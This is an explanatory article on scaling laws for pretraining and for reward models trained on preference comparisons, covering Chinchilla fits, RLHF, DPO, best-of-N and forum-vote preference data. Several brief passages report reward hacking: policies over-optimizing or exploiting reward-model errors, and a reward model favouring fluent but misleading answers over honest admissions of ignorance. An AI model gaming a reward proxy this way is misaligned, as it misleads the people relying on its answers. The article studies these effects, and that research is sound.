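# Scaling laws and preference data: how far the pretraining results carry over, and why good comparisons are hard to scale

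## Pretraining scaling laws and how preference data is used

Developers build a large language model, a neural network that continues text, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn the model into something people can use by showing it examples of good answers, training it on judgements of which of two answers is better, and rewarding it for solving problems that a program can check. Preference data is a collection of comparisons, each consisting of one prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one.

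Pretraining has scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict performance from the amount of data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the amount of computation. If something similar holds for preference data, a team that has paid for 50,000 comparisons could predict how much another 50,000 would improve its model.

### The power law in dataset size

Pretraining scaling laws predict a model's loss on text it has not seen. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 14 percent.

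Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on the amount of text. They took one network design, trained it on subsets of a collection of web pages, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text ceased to fall. The results lay close to a simple curve:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

Here D is the number of training tokens, and D_c is a constant, about 5.4 × 10^13, that depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how fast the loss falls as data grows. Every doubling of the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or about 0.94, whether from one billion tokens to two or from ten billion to twenty. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

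The evidence for this line covers a narrower range than its reputation suggests. Kaplan and colleagues claim eight orders of magnitude for compute and six for parameters, but only "over two" for data. Their smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, did not fit their joint formula for data and model size. The formula also predicts that the loss approaches zero as the data grows. They knew this could not be right, since nobody can predict natural text perfectly, but they saw no sign that their models were near the limit.

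### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

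These numbers were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered the losses of 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure, fitted the same formula again, and found two mistakes. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of that paper's lead authors confirmed the second mistake.

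The table gives both sets of values and a worked example of going from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens. The last three rows are calculated from the fitted values.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data term at 100 billion tokens | 0.302 | 0.197 |
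| Data term at 200 billion tokens | 0.248 | 0.153 |
| Fall in the data term | 18% | 22% |

For a model of 10 billion parameters, doubling the data lowers the total loss from 2.16 to 2.11 under the original fit and from 2.17 to 2.13 under the corrected fit. This removes about a fifth of the data term but only 2 or 2.5 percent of the total loss. The exponent alone doesn't determine the gain from more data. The corrected fit has the steeper exponent but the smaller gain, 0.044 nats against 0.054, because it assigns more of the loss to the floor, which leaves less for data to remove.

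The correction mattered because the formula is mainly used to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more text. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at the scale of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their laws. The corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla and recommended by the paper's two other estimation methods.

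### What made the laws useful

Four properties made these curves worth having, and preference data may have or lack each of them.

Pretraining loss follows a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude, so small runs carry information about large ones. The curve has been better at describing existing runs than at predicting new ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the losses of larger runs poorly, and that the errors grow as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens. *Skaling* (2026) offers a different formula, which on one collection of runs more than halves the error in extrapolating to larger datasets. This newer work mostly disputes the shape of the curve rather than its existence, and according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the fitting method from 2022 is still widely used.

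The second is a stable exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web text and on computer code. The best network size grew as the 0.50 power of compute on the web text and as the 0.53 power on the code, so a developer could use the same recipe for different bodies of text, at least when training uses each text only once. The data exponent β is much less settled. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs, those with the smaller compute budgets, and obtained about 0.44 or 0.46 depending on whether the fit used the logarithm of the loss or the loss itself. The original paper gave 0.28 and the correction 0.37, so estimates from this one experiment vary widely. Experimental design also affects the results. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the network 5.5 times larger and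 use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion, and attributed much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length.

Third, the loss has a floor, estimated at 1.69 to about 1.9 nats. By these estimates, most of a loss of 2.17 can never be removed, and more data or parameters can reduce only the remainder.

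The last property is that the loss tracks general ability. Nobody wants low loss for its own sake. Chinchilla used the same compute as an older model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It reached lower loss on every part of a varied collection of test texts. It also averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, an examination across dozens of academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The tracking is loose at the level of single subjects: Gopher stayed ahead in four, among them college mathematics and econometrics. The two models also differed in some details of training, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. But one number, cheap to compute on any held-out text, moved in the same direction as a great many tasks that people care about. (The formula gives the amount of text that a developer should want, whether or not that much public text exists.)

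### From a labelled pair to a trained policy

Pretraining data trains the model directly, since each token is a target for prediction. Comparisons usually affect the model less directly. In an early and well-documented example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same method to general written instructions and produced InstructGPT.

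Stiennon and colleagues started with a pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations, which in this case were summaries written by people. For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including this model, later versions of it and the original human authors. They then showed labellers two summaries at a time and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons.

Next comes a step from labels to scores. Suppose that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

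P(first preferred to second) = σ(r(first) − r(second))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert traces to a 1952 statistics paper in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training. The model makes a strong assumption about people because it rules out circular preferences, in which someone prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Lambert objects that real preferences can be circular, that they shift with framing, and that they have many dimensions, which the model reduces to one number.

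A reward model learns these scores. Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the fine-tuned language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number. They then trained it to make the labels probable, which means minimizing the average over all comparisons of:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, this loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point lower. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the loss. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and researchers set one by convention.

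The reward model then stands in for the labellers. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model under training) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximize is:

average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. For each answer that the policy writes, take the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model; KL is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two models are identical. The weight λ sets the price of moving away. (Most papers write β for this weight, which has no connection with the data exponent above.)

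Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and it may be inaccurate on answers far from its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the term overoptimization for optimizing a policy against the score so far that true quality declines.

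Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model because it needs no further training of the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This selection also moves the output away from the starting model, though slowly. The usual formula for the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Many papers treat the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when the N samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, as with long answers and moderate N.

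### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the reward model from the chain. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty has an exact form:

best policy(answer) = starting model(answer) × e^(r/λ) / Z

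Z is a constant for each prompt, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(answer) = λ log [best policy(answer) / starting model(answer)] + λ log Z

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. That model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy, the starting model and the labelled pair, with no separate reward anywhere:

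−log σ(λ log [policy(preferred) / starting model(preferred)] − λ log [policy(rejected) / starting model(rejected)])

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL limit still applies because the formula includes the starting model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

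A reward model can score answers that no person has labelled, so 65,000 comparisons can guide training on any number of new samples. But DPO in its basic form learns only from the answers in the labelled pairs.

### Three things to plot against the number of comparisons

"Does more preference data help?" has at least three meanings, because researchers can put three different quantities on the vertical axis.

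Reward model loss is the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) on comparisons held out from training. It is the closest counterpart to the pretraining loss because both are negative log probabilities. A reward model that has learned nothing and gives every answer the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Accuracy ignores the size of the score difference, so it can rank models differently than loss does. A reward model that scores the preferred answer 0.1 higher in every pair has 100 percent accuracy, but its loss is 0.64, hardly better than guessing. If another model scores the preferred answer 3 higher in nine pairs out of ten and 3 lower in the tenth, its accuracy falls to 90 percent, but its loss is much better, at 0.35.

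Something similar happens with real data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30 percent of the labels in four public preference datasets before training reward models on them. The models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, but the probabilities they assigned to preferred answers clustered around one half, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed much of the damage.

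The third quantity is the gain in the policy's true quality, which is what developers ultimately want. Stiennon and colleagues measured quality by asking people to compare the policy's summaries with the human-written originals. People preferred the model's summary 61 percent of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, but only 43 percent of the time for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. Measuring quality this way requires new human judgements for every point on the curve. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It both labels the comparisons and grades the final policy, so true quality, as the experiment defines it, can always be measured.

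A rise in reward model accuracy need not bring a matching rise in policy quality. Lambert calls accuracy on reward model benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". The held-out comparisons contain answers from existing models, but training moves the policy towards new answers, which the reward model may score more or less accurately than the test suggested. The gain also depends on how strongly the policy is optimized for the score. The same reward model gives different results with best-of-4 and best-of-1,000, so a plot of policy quality against the number of comparisons is hard to interpret without knowing how much optimization went into each point.

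## How reward model accuracy grows with more comparisons

Most published curves plot a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons against the number of comparisons in its training data. Papers from 2020 to 2022 found that each doubling of the data adds between one and two percentage points of accuracy. Those experiments covered far narrower ranges than the pretraining studies and tested one kind of data at a time. Later work found that the gain varies widely between datasets.

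### Summaries and web answers

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, so it raised accuracy by a little over three points.

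With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model began to approach the accuracy of a single human, which left little room for improvement. On summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on, it matched the labellers' choices 66.5 percent of the time, while the labellers matched each other 66.9 percent of the time. But when labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people.

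In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. Labellers compared pairs of answers, each with its references. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained its final reward models on about 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4, with a noisier trend.

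A larger model helped more than additional data for summaries, but less for web answers. One possible reason is that WebGPT's models were already much larger (760 million to 175 billion parameters) than those used for summaries and its dataset much smaller, so there was less to gain from increasing model size. But the tasks and labelling instructions also differed, and neither experiment can separate these causes.

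### A formula for accuracy

The best-known formula comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model saw every comparison once, and they tested it along the way, so its accuracy after 20,000 comparisons stands in for that of a model trained on only 20,000. This takes much less compute than training a separate model for each dataset size, though a model trained for exactly that long, with its learning rate lowered towards the end, might do somewhat better.

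On the helpfulness data, the results roughly fit:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the accuracy is 72 percent.

Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm next to the formula, and the size of the predicted gains depends on it. Elsewhere, they write log(64) ≈ 4.2 and (log 10)/400 ≈ 1/174, which are true only for natural logarithms. If the formula also uses natural logarithms, doubling the comparisons adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about one percentage point, which is close to the figure for summaries. Doubling the parameters adds about half a point.

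Suppose that a developer with 80,000 comparisons wants to lift accuracy from 72 to 80 percent without changing the model:

0.015 × ln(D / 80,000) = 0.08

ln(D / 80,000) = 5.33

D = 80,000 × e^5.33 ≈ 80,000 × 207 ≈ 16.6 million

The developer would need about 200 times the data. With base-10 logarithms, it would be about 215,000 times, or 17 billion comparisons. Anthropic's helpfulness collection at this stage of the project contained about 96,000 comparisons. Reaching the same accuracy by enlarging the model instead would take about 92,000 times as many parameters.

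The figure of 16.6 million is an illustration, not a forecast, because a small error in the slope changes the answer a lot. Slopes from 0.0145 to 0.0155 all round to 0.015, but they give answers from 14 to 20 million comparisons. With WebGPT's slope of 1.8 points per doubling, the answer would be 1.7 million.

The formula also fits only one kind of data. Bai and colleagues had a second collection, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, and the trends were less regular when they trained on a mixture of the two collections. The formula did not fit the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, where the learning curves changed qualitatively somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues guess that this has to do with the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Yet Stiennon and colleagues had reported steady average gains from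 the same data.

D also excludes the comparisons constructed from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which Bai and colleagues used to train the reward models before training them on any of these human comparisons. The formula describes what crowdworkers' labels add after that first stage, and a developer who skipped that stage might find a different curve.

### Why the line has to bend

Accuracy can't stay linear in log D indefinitely, because every doubling of the data would add the same number of points and accuracy cannot pass 100 percent. Bai's line reaches 100 percent at about 10 trillion comparisons, which no one will ever collect. The real ceiling is much lower, since people often disagree about which answer is better.

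Reward model accuracy approaches a ceiling with more comparisons, much as loss in the pretraining formula approaches a floor. The accuracy curve flattens as it nears the ceiling. Over a short range, the curve is hard to tell from a straight line.

In a made-up case, accuracy on some test can never exceed 80 percent, and a reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons scores 72 percent. If the next doubling of the data adds 1.04 points, as Bai's formula predicts, it closes 13 percent of the 8-point gap. If every doubling closed 13 percent of the remaining gap, the three doublings before 80,000 comparisons would have added 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 points, and the next three would add 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With 16.6 million comparisons, the model would reach 77.3 percent instead of the 80 percent that Bai's formula predicts, and no amount of data would take it to 80.

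An experiment over three or four doublings can hardly distinguish these two curves. On a test set of 5,500 comparisons, the number WebGPT held out, an accuracy near 70 percent has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the differences between successive gains in the example. Testing every model on the same pairs cancels some of the noise, but collecting far more data is the surest way to tell the curves apart.

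### Past a million comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on a family of Meta's chat models, reports 2,919,326 comparisons. Of these, 1,418,091 came from Meta's own annotators, 1,038,480 from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the rest from six other public datasets. Meta's researchers trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of data, and accuracy was still rising at the largest amount.

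Meta's experiment used the data it collected week by week, so it can show accuracy improving up to at most Meta's own 1.4 million comparisons. People sometimes cite it as evidence that accuracy keeps improving up to 2.9 million examples, as Shen and colleagues do. The report plots the results but doesn't give a slope. Each new weekly batch also contained answers from the latest chat models, because Meta had found that reward models quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in their training data. Reward models trained on more data therefore also had newer data, and the curve doesn't separate the two effects.

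Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2 percent on Meta's own helpfulness test, well below the 72 percent that Bai's formula gives for 80,000 comparisons. The same model scored 72.0 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 75.5 percent on the OpenAI summaries and 80.0 percent on a collection of Reddit posts from Stanford. Its training data also included public datasets, which may have raised those scores. But because a single model's scores varied by about 17 points, much of the difference must come from the tests.

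The annotators' own ratings explain part of it. They marked how strongly they preferred the better answer, and *Llama 2* reports helpfulness accuracy for each grade:

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Accuracy of the helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Meta kept the near-ties, while Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. The same reward model is more accurate on a dataset with fewer near-ties.

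Reward model accuracy is hard to compare over the life of a project because the comparisons tend to get harder as the policy improves. Both answers in a pair are then more likely to be good, and Bai and colleagues found that accuracy is lower on pairs in which both answers score highly. A team that tests each reward model on its newest comparisons could therefore measure no gain in accuracy even though the reward model is getting better.

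### Four datasets with different slopes

Shen and colleagues ran the same experiment on four public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, UltraFeedback contains comparisons labeled by AI, the LMSYS data come from a website where users vote between two chatbots, and SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The datasets held about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons each, and the reward models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

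SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model. On every dataset, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones did. Bai's formula doesn't account for this difference. It adds separate terms for parameters and comparisons, so doubling the data raises accuracy by one point whether the model has 13 million or 52 billion parameters. If larger models do gain less, a developer who measures the slope on a small reward model to save money will overestimate how much the large one gains from more data.

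The table collects the slopes. The Bai figures are calculated from the formula with natural logarithms.

| | Comparisons | Points per doubling of comparisons | Points per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Nakano and colleagues, web answers | up to about 16,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | up to about 96,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
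| Shen and colleagues, SafeRLHF | up to about 30,000 | 2.4 to 4.7 | not given |

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a reward model needs to reach 95 percent of the accuracy it gets from the whole. It needed 10 to 25 percent of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, and at least half of SafeRLHF. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the LMSYS dataset is about as large as SafeRLHF, yet accuracy levelled off sooner with it. Some datasets seem to contain much more repetition than others.

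The 95 percent mark is lenient, though, because guessing already gives 50 percent accuracy. If the full dataset gives 70 percent, 95 percent of that is 66.5, so the data beyond that mark would still supply 3.5 of the 20 points the model gains over guessing. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much the full dataset adds over the first 10 to 25 percent. That figure would be more useful to a buyer than the number of pairs.

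### When the tests disagree

All these slopes were measured on test sets drawn from the same source as the training data, but developers usually want a reward model that works on other data. Shen and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning. For most datasets and most tasks, larger training sets did not improve the score, and sometimes lowered it.

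The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores at every sample size, HH-RLHF the best reasoning scores and SafeRLHF the best safety scores. In one case, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety. It could not have been on reasoning, where HH-RLHF led at every sample size. For a developer who cares about one kind of judgement, a small dataset focused on it can be more useful than a general one fourteen times as large.

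Gains on RewardBench do not always carry over to other benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their results on newer benchmarks. The scores rose together overall, but as RewardBench scores went from about 80 to above 90, results on the other benchmarks could improve, decline or stay the same. One 27-billion-parameter model scores 95.0 on RewardBench and averages 67.0 on six other benchmarks, while one of the paper's own models, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 85.2 and averages 68.6. The paper also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

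*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unreleased questions that real users had asked chatbots. In most of the test, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 percent instead of 50. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in use. The score correlated strongly with the quality of the answers selected in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, the score was helpful but didn't rank reward models reliably. The trained policy could turn out much worse if the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy. They warn against simply taking the reward model at the top of the leaderboard.

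WebGPT had reported a similar difference four years earlier. Nakano and colleagues used a separate reward model to estimate how people would judge the model's answers, and found that it predicted well as long as they weren't training the policy by reinforcement learning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning leads the policy to write new answers, which may exploit errors in the reward model that the test didn't cover.

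Bai and colleagues' reward models did well on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, scoring 86 percent. In the three cases that the largest model got most confidently wrong, it preferred a thorough, fluent but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. Three errors barely affect an accuracy score, but a policy that learns to write such answers would collect high rewards for them. When Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with crowdworkers' actual choices between trained policies, the predictions were much too optimistic, partly because the test conversations differed from those the crowdworkers had.

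The Llama 2 report claims that a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model, but the claim depends heavily on its condition that everything else is equal.

Malik and colleagues also found that a second pass over the same comparisons can improve a reward model. Developers had usually stopped after one, and Meta's researchers did so because longer training had led to overfitting in their early experiments. A second pass takes some extra computation but no new labels, so a developer might try it before paying for more data.

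### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with much larger datasets suggest that the number of comparisons alone is an even poorer guide to accuracy. Working with an early collection of 16 million pairs, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million pairs without checking their quality did not raise their reward models' average benchmark score above that of the initial model. The score kept rising when they added pairs that had passed their selection process. In the final training run, an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on about 290,000 selected pairs, or 1.8 percent of the total. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel study by Wang and colleagues, using 15 million forum pairs, found scaling for objective preferences but not for subjective ones.

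The closest thing to a pretraining scaling law for reward models relates loss to model size and compute, not to the number of human comparisons. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains a reward model to tell the outputs of different policies apart, which requires no human labels. Validation loss then falls as a power law in the number of parameters and in compute, with R² values of about 0.99 (a perfect fit would be 1). Both curves assume that there is enough data. They are encouraging for scaling up reward models, but they don't show how much another 50,000 human judgements would improve one.

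*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 in an experiment where a gold reward model defines true quality. It measures the best gain in quality that each reward model achieves through best-of-N, rather than the reward model's accuracy. A straight line in the number of comparisons fits this gain poorly, with an R² of 0.571. A line in the logarithm of that number fits very well (0.990), as does a line in the square root of the logarithm (0.992), which the paper's theory predicts. These two fits are too close to show which form is right. Under the plain logarithm, every doubling of the comparisons adds the same gain, whereas under the square root, the doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as the doubling from 600 to 1,200.

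## Preferences drawn from forum votes, user conversations and web text

Paid labellers supplied most of the human comparisons described so far. People also judge answers without pay when they vote on a forum reply or tell a chatbot that it got something wrong. Developers can turn these judgements into training data at very little labelling cost.

Askell and colleagues proposed preference model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They trained a reward model, also called a preference model, on public forum data before training it on human comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) credit them with showing that a model pretrained this way needs fewer human comparisons later, and that pairs of replies work better as training data than longer rankings. Bai and colleagues included the step in their own training in 2022. But Askell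 and colleagues had only about 5,000 human comparisons, and they did not study how the result depends on the amount of forum data. Wang and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, later studied this.

### From votes to pairs

On question-and-answer forums, readers vote replies up or down. Wang and colleagues use the question as the prompt, draw two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and label the reply with more net votes as preferred. On StackExchange, a network of more than 170 mostly technical boards, the person who asked can also accept a reply, which counts as one extra upvote. Most questions have a single reply and many replies have no votes, so a large part of the forum yields no pairs.

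A vote is a looser judgement than a labeller's comparison. Nobody has to read both replies before voting, and the totals also depend on how many people saw each reply and how early it appeared. Wang and colleagues tested whether a wider gap in votes makes a better label by training on pairs grouped by the size of the gap. They concluded that the size makes no real difference, though their scores vary somewhat more than that suggests. Gaps of one or two votes gave 79.9 percent on RewardBench, against 84 to 86 percent for wider ones. But on RM-Bench, which tests chat, code, mathematics and safety, the narrowest gaps gave the best score.

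To choose a forum, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The first column of the table shows its accuracy, in percent, on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. The second shows its accuracy on tasks with a known right answer.

| Training pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Tasks with a right answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
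|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

StackExchange data gave the best results on every test, and data from its mathematics board alone did nearly as well, even at predicting what Chatbot Arena users like. Wang and colleagues infer that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. The results also fit a narrower explanation, which is that a model can learn the same standard from any of the boards because they share rules and a voting culture.

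They had first assumed that forum votes were noisy, and removed the pairs that an existing reward model ranked differently from the votes. This raised the RewardBench score of the model trained on Quora data from 69.0 to 85.4, but barely changed the score for StackExchange. They then trained on the StackExchange pairs they had removed. The model trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement scored 15.8 percent on RewardBench, which means it usually ranked the worse answer higher. They take this as a reason to treat the removed votes as preferences rather than noise.

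The experiment can't support that conclusion. Even if the voters had tossed a coin for every pair, the pairs on which the coin and the reward model disagreed would still be labeled in exactly the reverse of the reward model's ranking, and a model trained on them would still learn that reversed ranking.

### Three patterns in the loss

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used about 15 million StackExchange pairs, five times as many as in the whole Llama 2 collection, and showed each pair to the model once. They report results for models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets, none of which came from StackExchange.

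On three adversarial tests, the worse answer looks good but has a flaw, such as a false statement or a drift off topic. The loss on these tests fell as a power law in the number of training pairs, at every model size. This is the closest counterpart to the pretraining curves found so far for human preference data of this kind. It matters in practice because policies learn to exploit reward models that miss such flaws.

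Six objective tests, with known right answers, covered programming, mathematics, science and following precise instructions. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on others, including a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only above a certain size. They tested only three sizes, with a tenfold gap between the upper two, so they could not say at what size the ability appears or how suddenly.

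The remaining three tests are subjective. Their labels come from Chatbot Arena users, the trained annotators of a dataset called HelpSteer2, and GPT-4. As the amount of forum data grew, the loss on each test levelled off early or even rose, and the largest model did about as well as the middle-sized one.

A reward model's loss can rise without its ranking getting worse. Suppose a model ranks 63 percent of pairs correctly and the two scores in each pair always differ by 1. Its loss is 0.68. If training doubles every difference to 2 and changes no ranking, the loss rises to 0.87, because the model is more confident in the same mistakes. Growing confidence could therefore explain why the loss rose, but it would not explain why the loss failed to fall.

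### The explanation by style

Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum-trained model and the subjective labels favor different styles. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. On held-out StackExchange pairs, it agreed with voters 82 percent of the time when they preferred the longer reply and 57 percent when they preferred the shorter. It was already using other cues, since always choosing the longer reply would give 100 and 0. With more training, accuracy stayed about level where voters preferred the longer reply and rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs where they preferred the shorter. The model's choices also became less correlated with length, though they remained more correlated with it than the voters' choices were.

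This makes the model better at predicting StackExchange votes, but it could cost accuracy on a test whose labellers like long answers. To measure that, Wang and colleagues predicted each test label from two things at once:

P(first preferred) = σ(α × difference in reward + β × difference in style)

Style means length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. α and β were chosen to fit the labels of each test set, and the loss was compared with the loss when β was zero. The β term accounts for the labellers' preferences about length and formatting, so the rest of the fit depends on how well the rewards predict their other preferences.

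Controlling for style changed the loss substantially on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the change grew with training, as the explanation predicts. It also put the largest model ahead of the middle one, except on the GPT-4 labels, so style had been obscuring some of the benefit of model size.

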